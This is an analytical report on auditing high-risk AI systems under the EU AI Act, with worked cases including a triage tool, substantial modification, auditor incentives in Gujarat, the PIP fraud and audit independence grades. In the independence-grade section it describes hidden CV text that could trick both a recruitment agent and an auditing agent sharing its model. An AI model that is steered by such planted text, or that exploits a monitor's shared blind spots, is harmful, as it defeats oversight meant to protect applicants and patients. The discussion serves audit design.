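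### Faults, documents and incident records

The rule of three limits what an auditor can conclude from a test that finds no failures, but a confirmed failure can be strong evidence even from a tiny sample. If changing the name on a CV from Anna to Adam raises the score by 20 points every time, the auditor knows that the tool responds to names. The software firm can't object that the sample was too small, but it can argue that the case is unrealistic, which would be fair if the CV were gibberish, or that such cases are rare, which it should have to show.

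Clean results also become more convincing when other evidence supports them. Suppose the stadium has already used its system on 20 match days, with a million comparisons each day, and the stewards' records show that they wrongly stopped 15 people. That suggests a false match rate of just under one in a million in real lighting and with real crowds. The clean test with 3,000 comparisons could rule out only rates above about one in a thousand.

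However, the stewards' records show only one kind of error, because a visitor whom they wrongly stop will protest and show identification, while a banned fan whom the system misses walks in unnoticed. The maker can measure these misses by adding volunteers' photographs to the list and sending the volunteers past the cameras. The documents show whether the software had the same settings in the test and on match days. Without them, the auditor could combine a low false-match rate from strict settings with a low miss rate from lenient ones, even though the system may never achieve both at once.

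Suppose, with invented numbers, a serious fault has a 60 per cent chance of escaping a review of the documents, a 30 per cent chance of escaping the tests and a 50 per cent chance of leaving no trace in the incident records. If these chances are independent, which they often won't be, only 9 per cent of serious faults escape all three. For example, if the maker never thought about wheelchair users, whom the cameras see from an unusual angle, the documents won't mention them, the tests won't include them and the stewards may not record the problem separately. The auditor should therefore spend some of the testing budget on people and situations that the maker's documents leave out.

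A system new to the market has no incident records from ordinary use, which is a disadvantage of assessing it before sale. A limited trial in one or two stadiums could provide some records. Rejected applicants rarely complain, so the CV tool's auditor might learn little even from years of use and has to rely more on tests.

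## Whether the audited system is the system in use

An auditor tests one version of a system, with particular settings, for a stated purpose. Providers update software far more often than auditors test it, so a hospital that relies on a year-old report may be running a version the auditor never tested.

Suppose an authority has listed a triage tool that helps emergency departments decide which patients a doctor should see first. The tool uses a general-purpose language model, rented from another company, to read the nurse's notes and the patient's measurements, then marks the patient as urgent or not urgent. The auditor tested version 3.2 on adults in large city hospitals and found that it missed 40 of 1,000 urgent patients, or 4 per cent. Suppose also that the tool counts as a medical device, so a notified body assesses it in the EU.

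### When EU law requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider makes no further sales and one hospital goes on using the system. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a modification is substantial if the provider had not planned it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose.

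The first condition lets providers make some updates without a new assessment if they describe the changes in advance in the technical documentation and have them assessed along with the first version. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that keep learning after sale. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment.

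How far the original report still applies after a planned change depends on how specific the plan is. An assessor could learn almost nothing from "We may improve the model from time to time." A better plan might let the provider retrain the model every three months on the same kind of records, but release a new version only if it misses no more than 5 per cent of urgent patients in any age group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, accepts plans of roughly this kind. An assessor who approves such a plan is vouching for a procedure, so a later buyer needs to know whether the provider followed it.

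The second condition is harder to apply, because the Act doesn't specify how large an effect on compliance has to be. The Commission's 2022 guide to EU product law offers some help. As Schnurr explains, it treats a change as substantial if the change goes beyond the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect, so a new assessment may be less work than it sounds.

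The European Commission plans more specific guidelines on substantial modification, according to its overview *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but they were still to come when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, from May 2026, cover which systems are high-risk.

Schnurr recommends that the guidance include examples of changes that do and don't meet the definition, as EU guidance on medical software already does, and that the definition exclude routine updates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared. These companies would benefit from a lenient rule, but published examples would help authorities just as much.

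### Retraining on new data

Suppose the provider retrains the triage tool on the past twelve months of patients and repeats the auditor's test.

| | Urgent patients | Missed by version 3.2 | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over eighty | 200 | 10 (5%) | 18 (9%) |
| Everyone else | 800 | 30 (3.75%) | 16 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 34 (3.4%) |

The tool has improved overall but become worse for patients over eighty. With only 200 of them, chance could explain part of the increase in errors, but not enough to ignore it. The auditor's description of the design and the staff procedures may still be accurate, but the error rates are out of date. Under the plan with a 5 per cent limit for every age group, the provider could not release this version as a planned change.

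*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a more complicated case. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings many older patients to an emergency department, and the provider of its triage system retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds a new kind of explanation and constraints to reduce age bias, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians find that the explanations have become useless for talking to families. A provider that monitored only accuracy would have had no reason to request another audit.

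Retraining one system can also undermine the audit of another. In an example of Schnurr's, a hospital uses software to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system on the ward uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first provider recalibrates its software on newer patients, as planned. The ward system's provider tested it with scores that had a different meaning, so it may now raise alarms too late. Neither system, judged separately, has undergone a substantial modification. An auditor can reduce this problem by recording which systems supply the inputs, and in which versions.

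### A new model from the supplier

Suppose the supplier replaces the language model inside the triage tool with a newer one. The triage firm hasn't changed its own code and the nurse's screen looks the same, but a different model now interprets her notes. A hospital can learn little about the updated tool from the auditor's test results until somebody compares the two versions.

The firm can compare the two versions fairly cheaply by running both on the same patients and asking doctors to review the cases where they disagree. If the versions agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen urgent patients, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below about 0.1 per cent. The new version can miss a patient only if the old one did too or the two disagree, so its miss rate can be at most about 0.1 percentage points higher for patients like these. Similar error rates would be weaker evidence that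 the versions behave alike, because each could miss a different 4 per cent of urgent patients.

According to Schnurr, whether the Act requires a new assessment depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. The firm also has to find out that the supplier has changed the model, and Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies in the supply chain should notify one another about modifications. The firm already needs a written agreement with its supplier on information and technical access, and it should use that agreement to lock the model version and to require notice before the supplier withdraws that version.

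### A new prompt or tool

The prompt here is the standing instructions that the triage tool sends to the language model with each patient's details. Adding one sentence, such as an instruction to choose "not urgent" in doubtful cases, could make the tool miss many more urgent patients without any retraining. A version number that covers only the model would stay the same. Schnurr suggests that guidance distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and human supervision, since any of them can alter the risk.

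Connecting the system to new software can matter even more. If the provider lets it look up old hospital records, an auditor would have to check whether outdated diagnoses distort its recommendations. If the provider lets it reorder the patient queue by itself, the auditor's findings on human oversight no longer hold, because a nurse no longer reads each recommendation before it takes effect. That change would very probably be a substantial modification if the provider had not planned it, while correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt almost certainly would not be.

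If the hospital itself makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25, with all the duties that involves. It is less clear what happens when a hospital uses the provider's own settings page to raise the score at which a patient counts as urgent. Schnurr gives a similar change to a hiring tool as an example of a grey area. The auditor could avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the whole range of settings that hospitals can choose.

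An AI agent's behaviour can change without an update, for instance as the agent builds up a memory of earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. This seems right, because a provider that can't trace a change can't show that the change stayed within the limits of the assessment. The conclusion doesn't rule out every agent that adapts, since a provider could log what its agent remembers, test the agent at intervals and reset it if its results get worse.

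### A different kind of hospital

A children's hospital could buy the exact version that the auditor tested and still have no evidence that it works there, because the auditor tested it only on adults, whose normal heart rates differ from children's. The Act defines intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes. If the instructions limit the tool to adults, a provider that extends them to children is changing the intended purpose. If the instructions say only "emergency departments", using the tool on children may not legally change its purpose, although there is just as little evidence that it works for them. Schnurr notes that the Act is ambiguous about how far a provider can widen a purpose within a single listed use.

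A tool can be much less useful in another hospital even if its miss rate is the same. Suppose it catches 96 per cent of urgent patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

| Per 1,000 patients | Urgent | Urgent and flagged | Flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large city hospital | 200 | 192 | 80 | 71% |
| Small walk-in clinic | 20 | 19 | 98 | 16% |

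The clinic's nurses would see about five false alarms for every real one, and might start to ignore them.

Studies of medical AI suggest that performance often falls at new sites. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for reading medical images. Seventy did worse on outside data than on their developers' own data, 21 of them substantially, by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers of weak algorithms may not publish outside tests, so performance could fall more than these results suggest.

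In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the tool as hospitals should before using it. If Epic is right, a hospital needs evidence about the tool as tuned for its own patients, which a general report can't provide.

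The Act gives providers some reason to test a system in its intended setting. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflects that setting is presumed to meet the corresponding data requirement. But the article doesn't oblige a hospital to repeat the tests on its own patients.

### Certificates, audits and monitoring

A notified body's certificate is valid for up to five years for products such as the triage tool and up to four for Annex III systems such as stadium face recognition. Article 44 allows extensions of the same length only after a reassessment. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline.

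The AI Act requires the notified body to audit the provider's quality management system periodically but sets no interval. Medical device law requires an audit at least once a year, and surveillance under ISO/IEC 42001 is also yearly.

The maker of the stadium system must also tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Device law has a similar rule, which would apply to the triage tool. The provider of the CV tool has no notified body, so it decides for itself whether a change is substantial. Its declaration of conformity has no expiry date. If the provider retrains the tool and wrongly concludes that the change isn't substantial, nobody outside the firm is likely to notice.

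All providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, using data from deployers and other sources, and check that they still comply. This monitoring is most needed for changes that nobody made on purpose, such as a new disease or an ageing population. Pooling data from several hospitals makes these changes much easier to detect. Suppose a hospital sees 500 urgent patients a year and the tool's miss rate rises from 4 to 8 per cent. The hospital would go from an average of fewer than two missed patients a month to a little over three. But even at the old rate, chance alone would produce three or more in almost one month in four, so the hospital might not notice the change for a long time. A provider with data from twelve such hospitals would see the monthly total rise from about 20 to 40, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

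### When two systems count as the same

Ferrario argues that the Act needs a clearer account of when two AI systems are the same. The first question is whether a system remains the same after a change. The Act addresses this through substantial modification, which gives a condition for a system becoming new but not a full test for its staying the same. Ferrario accepts that such a condition gives providers what they need. The second question is whether two systems in use at the same time count as one. He finds no test for this in the Act for systems outside product law.

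He answers both questions by comparing what the system is for, which requirements it has to meet, and how well it meets them. He proposes summarizing the last of these as an overall level, based on measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness. Small fluctuations would not change the level, but a larger fall would mean that the system no longer counts as the same one and would trigger a new assessment.

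Different versions of a listed system may be in use at the same time. Twelve hospitals may use the triage tool under one list entry, with different settings, and another company may sell it under a different name. If a patient dies after one hospital's copy rates her as not urgent, the authority has to decide which of the other copies to investigate. A provider may also run two versions in the same hospital, sending some patients' details to a new model to compare the results. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a trial counts as research or as use of a modified system.

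It is usually more useful for an authority to ask which audit findings still apply to the system in use than to reach a single verdict on whether it is the same system. Two copies can share a model but have different prompts. Because they share a model, a fault in one is a good reason to check the other, but because their prompts differ, a test of one provides little evidence about the other's miss rate. EU product law already takes this approach when it lets a manufacturer keep the tests that a change does not affect.

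An overall level could also hide harm. In the retraining example, the tool's average improved while it missed almost twice as many urgent patients over eighty. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify how they weight each measure. This would help an auditor object, but a separate limit for each important group would be safer. His framework is conceptual, and he has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

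Schnurr is right that small changes are a problem. If the provider allows each update to raise the miss rate by up to half a percentage point, ten updates of 0.4 points each would take it from 4 to 8 per cent without any of them exceeding the limit. Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether many small updates have together become substantial, though he warns of the extra burden. A less burdensome safeguard is to compare every update with the audited version instead of the previous one. The second update would then exceed the limit.

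### What recalls show about a check before sale

The best evidence on faults that appear after a check comes from American medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, about 6 per cent. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

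These figures show that a specialist regulator's approval doesn't rule out serious faults, and that some are found quickly. They don't show that 6 per cent of the devices were unsafe, because an American recall can be a software correction that leaves the device in use, and some recalls of scanners with AI features may have nothing to do with the AI. The share of faulty devices could also be higher, since unnoticed faults don't lead to recalls.

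The timing of the recalls is less striking than it looks, because many of the devices were fairly new and had little time for later recalls. If every device had been on sale for three years and recalls came at a steady rate, a third of them would fall in the first year. The study also cannot show how many faulty devices the FDA kept off the market, which one would need to know to judge whether the review was worthwhile.

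The results are even weaker evidence about private auditors, because the FDA is a public authority that can refuse permission to sell, and most AI devices reach the market through a procedure that compares them with a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. An auditor who tested the triage tool on thousands of patients might catch faults that this procedure misses, while one who only read the documents would probably catch fewer. Lee and colleagues found that recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation, which is a reason for a listing authority to ask for test results. But the study was observational, so it can't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

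### Keeping a list up to date

A listing authority can use four remedies to keep an old report from covering a new system.

| Remedy | For the triage tool | EU | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | The entry names version 3.2, including its model and prompt | Technical documents must give the version; the public database requires a reference that identifies the system | Unclear from published accounts |
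| Expiry date | The entry lapses unless the provider renews the audit | Yes for notified bodies' certificates; no for self-assessed systems | No published period |
| Duty to report changes | The provider tells the authority before it replaces the model | Yes, to the notified body if there is one; providers must also keep database entries current | Agencies update the lists, but published accounts mention no duty to repeat the audit |
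| Removal | The authority takes the tool off the list after a serious fault | Notified bodies can withdraw certificates and authorities can order recalls; the database shows the status | Updating presumably allows it, but the grounds are unclear |

The remedies work best together. A duty to report reveals only changes that the provider knows about and is willing to disclose. An expiry date also reveals slow changes in patients or equipment, but possibly years late. A version identifier takes almost no effort to add and lets a hospital compare the entry with the software on its computers. Kazakhstan could add one to its lists without changing the audit.

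If every update needed a new audit before release, a provider that found a dangerous fault could not fix it until the audit was done. An authority could let providers install urgent repairs at once and submit the test results within a month, while still requiring a new audit for any update that gives the system a new purpose or lets it take new actions without a nurse.

Removing a tool's entry warns future buyers but doesn't switch off the tool in the twelve hospitals that already use it. The authority should therefore inform those hospitals directly and publish the reason. A hospital can reasonably keep using the tool while asking what happened if the provider forgot to renew the audit, but it may have to stop at once if the authority removed the entry because the tool missed urgent patients.

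## Whether the auditor can be relied on

A hospital reading an audit report on the triage tool cannot repeat most of the audit, so it relies on the auditor's honesty and skill. In most AI audits the provider chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

Suppose an audit firm earns €50,000 a year from the triage tool's provider and expects to keep the client for five years. A negative opinion would put €250,000 of fees at risk. Suppose also that if the firm overlooked a serious fault and was found out, the damage to its reputation would cost it €1 million. A firm that cared only about money would overlook the fault whenever it put the chance of discovery below 25 per cent. Most auditors are probably not that cynical, but an auditor who wants to keep a client may believe the client's explanations too readily, without deciding to cheat.

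Credit ratings show a similar pattern. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### Independence, competence and liability

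An auditor can be independent but not competent, or the reverse. A university laboratory might have no financial tie to the triage tool's provider but no experience of testing language models. A specialist firm might know how to test the tool but get 40 per cent of its revenue from the provider. More training would help the laboratory but would not remove the firm's conflict of interest.

Liability determines who pays if the report is wrong. Even a skilled and independent auditor may owe the hospital nothing. EY's report on Google Play, for example, excluded the app store's users from those who could rely on it. An auditor who owes the hospital nothing has less to lose by rushing the audit, and a patient harmed by the tool may have nobody solvent to sue.

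### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, many plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

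Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

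The researchers divided 473 plants at random. At 240 of them nothing changed. The other 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
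- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants under the old rules. The table gives approximate figures, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' results for all pollutants combined.

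| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, roughly a third of the readings that auditors reported as compliant came from plants over the limit. Under the new rules, about one in twelve did, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

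For airborne particles, auditors working under the old rules reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, while repeat checks found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would not attract attention. This became less common under the new rules, but 39 per cent of the auditors' figures still fell in that range, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

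Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year). When the researchers compared each of these firms' reports under the two sets of rules, they still found higher reported pollution at the plants under the new rules, so differences in skill between firms can't explain the result. The higher fee also didn't make proper audits more profitable than skipping the work. By the researchers' estimate, doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, and the new rules paid only 21,000 more.

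The plants under the new rules then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. An accurate report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

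The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others, as the invented triage auditor illustrates. With a 20 per cent chance of a repeat check that exposes the fault, overlooking it costs the firm €200,000 on average, which is less than the €250,000 in fees. If an authority assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the €250,000 no longer depends on pleasing the provider, and the same repeat check becomes a strong deterrent. But if the authority assigned the auditor and paid a good fee without any checks, the auditor could skip the tests and still be paid.

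### What carries over to AI

The triage auditor has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat had, which is a good reason to expect similar behaviour. The most useful lesson may be that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not stop the Gujarat auditors from inventing figures for clients who had chosen them.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. EU law requires only "appropriate" accuracy from the triage tool, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether it complies. An authority would have to define the measurements before it could pay auditors for getting them right. Gujarat's auditors also knew how to measure pollution accurately but had little incentive to do so, whereas an auditor of an AI system may look hard for a fault and still miss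 it. A second auditor with the same test data would probably miss it too.

Software is easier to recheck than a factory in one respect. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so a different reading ten days later does not necessarily mean the first was false. If the provider saves version 3.2 of the triage tool with its model, prompt and settings, a second tester can examine the same system months later. An authority could keep a set of patient records that neither the provider nor the auditor has seen and run the tool on those. If it rechecked a random fifth of all audits, a firm that did ten audits a year would have an 11 per cent chance of having none of them rechecked.

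None of this would do much good if the listing authority ignored the results. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because a bad report could lead to a closure order. If the authority never removed a system that did badly on a recheck, providers would have little reason to improve their systems.

### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that contained industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants by March 2010, when French inspectors uncovered the fraud. A French court later sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

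PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and examined the design file. On that basis, PIP put the CE marking on its implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP could therefore hide the industrial silicone before each visit.

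Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the device rules required of a notified body, and the EU court answered on 16 February 2017 in case C-219/15.

The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the rules on notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law governs when a patient can claim damages from a notified body.

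National courts then reached different results. Schmitt lost her case in June 2017 because the German court saw no sign that TÜV Rheinland had overlooked a warning. In February 2020, in a health insurer's case, the same court accepted that notified bodies can be liable to patients under German tort law, and sent the case back to have the facts examined further. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to women who had sued. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it as well.

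The women had reason to sue the certifier because PIP was bankrupt and its insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. In June 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to this limit. A woman who had received her implants in Germany could therefore get nothing from PIP's insurer.

A software company could quite easily commit the same kind of fraud as PIP. The maker of the stadium face recognition system could have an expensive model assessed and then install a cheaper one in the stadiums. An auditor who read the design file and visited by appointment would not notice the switch. To catch it, the auditor could get a copy of the software from a stadium and run the original tests on it, or check whether the maker's invoices show that it bought as much computing power as the approved model needs.

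Under the device rules that EU lawmakers tightened in 2017, notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test products. That covers the triage tool, but the stadium system falls under the AI Act's own procedure, which requires periodic audits and only permits further tests. The 2017 ruling interpreted the old device rules and doesn't directly settle what the AI Act requires. If courts read the Act similarly, a notified body that made no surprise checks would probably be safe from a lawsuit until it received a warning sign.

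### The allegations against Delve

PIP deceived its certifier, whereas Delve, an American start-up that helps companies pass audits, is alleged to have produced unreliable audits itself. Delve sells software for obtaining compliance reports such as SOC 2, in which an accountant reports on how a company protects its customers' data. These reports cover information security, not how well an AI system works, but some AI companies buy them because large customers ask for them. Delve had more than 1,000 customers by its own count, and investors valued it at $300 million.

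On 18 March 2026 an anonymous author on the website Substack accused Delve of producing fraudulent reports. The main claims, according to Sherry's article *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine Inc., were that Delve fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, that hundreds of leaked reports were nearly identical, and that Indian "certification mills" approved them without proper checks.

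Delve denies this. In a reply on 20 March, it said reports overlap because most compliance software uses a fixed set of controls based on common standards. It said its templates are "starting points only", which customers must review and finish, and that customers could bring their own auditor or pick one from a network of independent, accredited firms. In April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and on data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up investor Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory.

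Neither article reports a finding by a court or a regulator. The Tech describes the author as a former client, while Sherry mentions speculation about a link to a competitor. One customer, the dictation company Wispr Flow, reviewed its own security and found gaps "between policy and implementation". That suggests its security fell short of its written policies, but doesn't show that Delve invented anything.

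Identical wording is also weak evidence on its own. BDO and EY used nearly the same sentence about two different social networks, and nobody has accused either auditor of fraud over it. Identical sample sizes and risk assessments for companies with very different risks would be much harder to explain.

In May 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, issued guidance for peer reviewers, who check the work of other audit firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not name Delve, explains that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the timelines look unreasonably short, for example, the reviewer may compare about five audits by different partners with one another and with earlier years. Audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures count as "nonconforming", and the firm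 may have to take corrective action.

Such a review can expose copying, but it doesn't repeat the original measurements, as the visits in Gujarat did. So an auditor who invented different evidence for each client could still pass.

The case also points to a conflict of interest that ordinary independence rules can miss. An auditor that gets fifty clients a year through one software platform depends on that platform more than on any client. If the platform promises customers a report within days, a slow and thorough auditor may stop getting referrals. A hospital checking the triage tool's audit should therefore ask who recommended the auditor as well as who paid for the work.

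### Safeguards in the AI Act

Articles 31 to 34 of the AI Act set the rules for notified bodies. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors must not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence. It must have enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

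Under Article 32, a body that follows the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to meet these requirements, as far as the standards cover them. Under Article 33, it may subcontract work only if the provider agrees, and it remains fully responsible for the result. Article 34 requires it to give its documents to the national authority on request, so the authority could get the files it needed to recheck a sample of assessments.

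These rules cover competence and many conflicts of interest, but the maker of the stadium system still pays its notified body and in most cases chooses it. The Act resembles Gujarat's old system in that respect. The exception is the new procedure under which the Commission entrusts certain assessments to a notified body, which the provider pays but does not choose.

Accreditation has similar limits, even with the extra rules of ISO/IEC 42006, because it covers an auditor's general competence and not each report. TÜV Rheinland held an official designation while PIP was deceiving it.

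Rotation is meant to stop auditors from getting too close to a client. EU law generally makes listed companies change their financial auditor after ten years, and medical device law generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The AI Act sets no such limit. Experience in Gujarat suggests that rotation achieves little if the client picks the successor, since a firm known for leniency can move on to the next client.

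An authority could help outsiders compare auditors by publishing how many positive opinions each firm has given and how many of them a recheck overturned. The number of positive opinions alone would be misleading, because without the recheck results outsiders could not tell whether a firm that passes 98 per cent of systems is lenient or has unusually good clients.

### Making auditors and providers pay

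Requiring auditors to compensate people harmed by careless reports gives them a stronger financial reason to be careful. But these claims are hard to prove. A patient harmed by a hospital's triage tool, for example, would have to show that the tool was faulty, that a competent auditor would have noticed, and that the hospital would then not have used it. Auditors could also respond to the risk by adding disclaimers or turning away unfamiliar systems, which are often the ones that most need an audit.

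Lawmakers can instead make the provider pay for the harm its system causes. In Burnat and Davidson's model, ordinary penalties are only as effective as the evidence available against the provider, who controls part of it. Penalties based on the harm itself give the provider a reason to reduce it even when detection is weak. In practice, someone still has to notice the harm and trace it to the system. This is more realistic for a patient whom the triage tool wrongly sent to the waiting room than for a rejected job applicant.

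The EU's new product liability rules are a partial step in this direction. They apply to software, including AI, that enters the market after 9 December 2026, and they make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. They cover injuries and damaged property but not a lost job offer, and they don't make auditors liable.

### Grading an audit's independence

Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not, but Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three separate grades, each from 0 to 3, mainly for audits of AI agents. The first is for who controls the auditor, the second is for how easily somebody could have altered the evidence, and the third is for the "substrate", their term for the AI models, software tools and safeguards that the audited system shares with any AI the auditor uses.

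| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider could edit |
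| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited firm hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Sealed records that reveal later changes |
| 3 | An outsider whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component | Records that specially protected hardware creates |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor for the recruitment agent that ranks and interviews applicants. The auditor uses a second agent, built on the same language model, to read the first agent's summaries of its own work. The audit gets a 3 for control but a 0 for each of the other two, so its overall grade is 0. If an applicant hid text in a CV that tricked the recruitment agent, the same text might well trick the auditing agent.

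Using models from different companies provides only limited independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. They therefore reserve the top substrate grade for audits that also use simple, repeatable checks without a trained model, such as a program that compares the agent's rejection emails with the employer's decisions. If a provider won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

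To illustrate the grades, they calculate how often different audits would catch and report faults that a purchasing agent had missed. An in-house team using an AI auditor from the same model family and ordinary logs would report 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. For most types of fault, an outside firm with the same model but better records would report 8.9 per cent. An in-house team with a different model, simple repeatable checks and protected records would report at least 51.6 per cent.

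These percentages follow from assumed values, not from measurements of real audits. Other plausible assumptions would put the 5.9 per cent between 2.0 and 15.7. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find themselves. It does show that hiring an outsider is not enough if the outsider relies on the same AI as the system under audit.

The lowest-grade rule can also rank auditors in the wrong order. In the model, the in-house team with the different AI has an overall grade of 1, yet it does better than an outside audit with grade 2 in every column, which reports only 45.8 per cent of most faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and want auditors to publish all three grades. They also give a notified body grade 3 for control, which seems generous because a notified body that the provider chooses and pays fits their description of grade 2.

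The scheme adds less for an ordinary scoring system such as the CV tool. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves consider a conventional audit sufficient for software that scores an application but leaves the decision to a human. The grades for control and evidence would still be useful on the report's first page, because they would take one line and a buyer could ask about any low grade.

### The case against keeping auditors at a distance

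The most practical objection is that there are too few auditors. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of certified firms could do the same job and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. The EU is short of notified bodies even when providers can choose among them. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that auditors with their top grade for control "barely exist". Strict independence rules shrink the pool further, since many people who understand face recognition have worked for the companies that make it. Letting former employees audit their old employer after a waiting period would exclude fewer of these people than a permanent ban.

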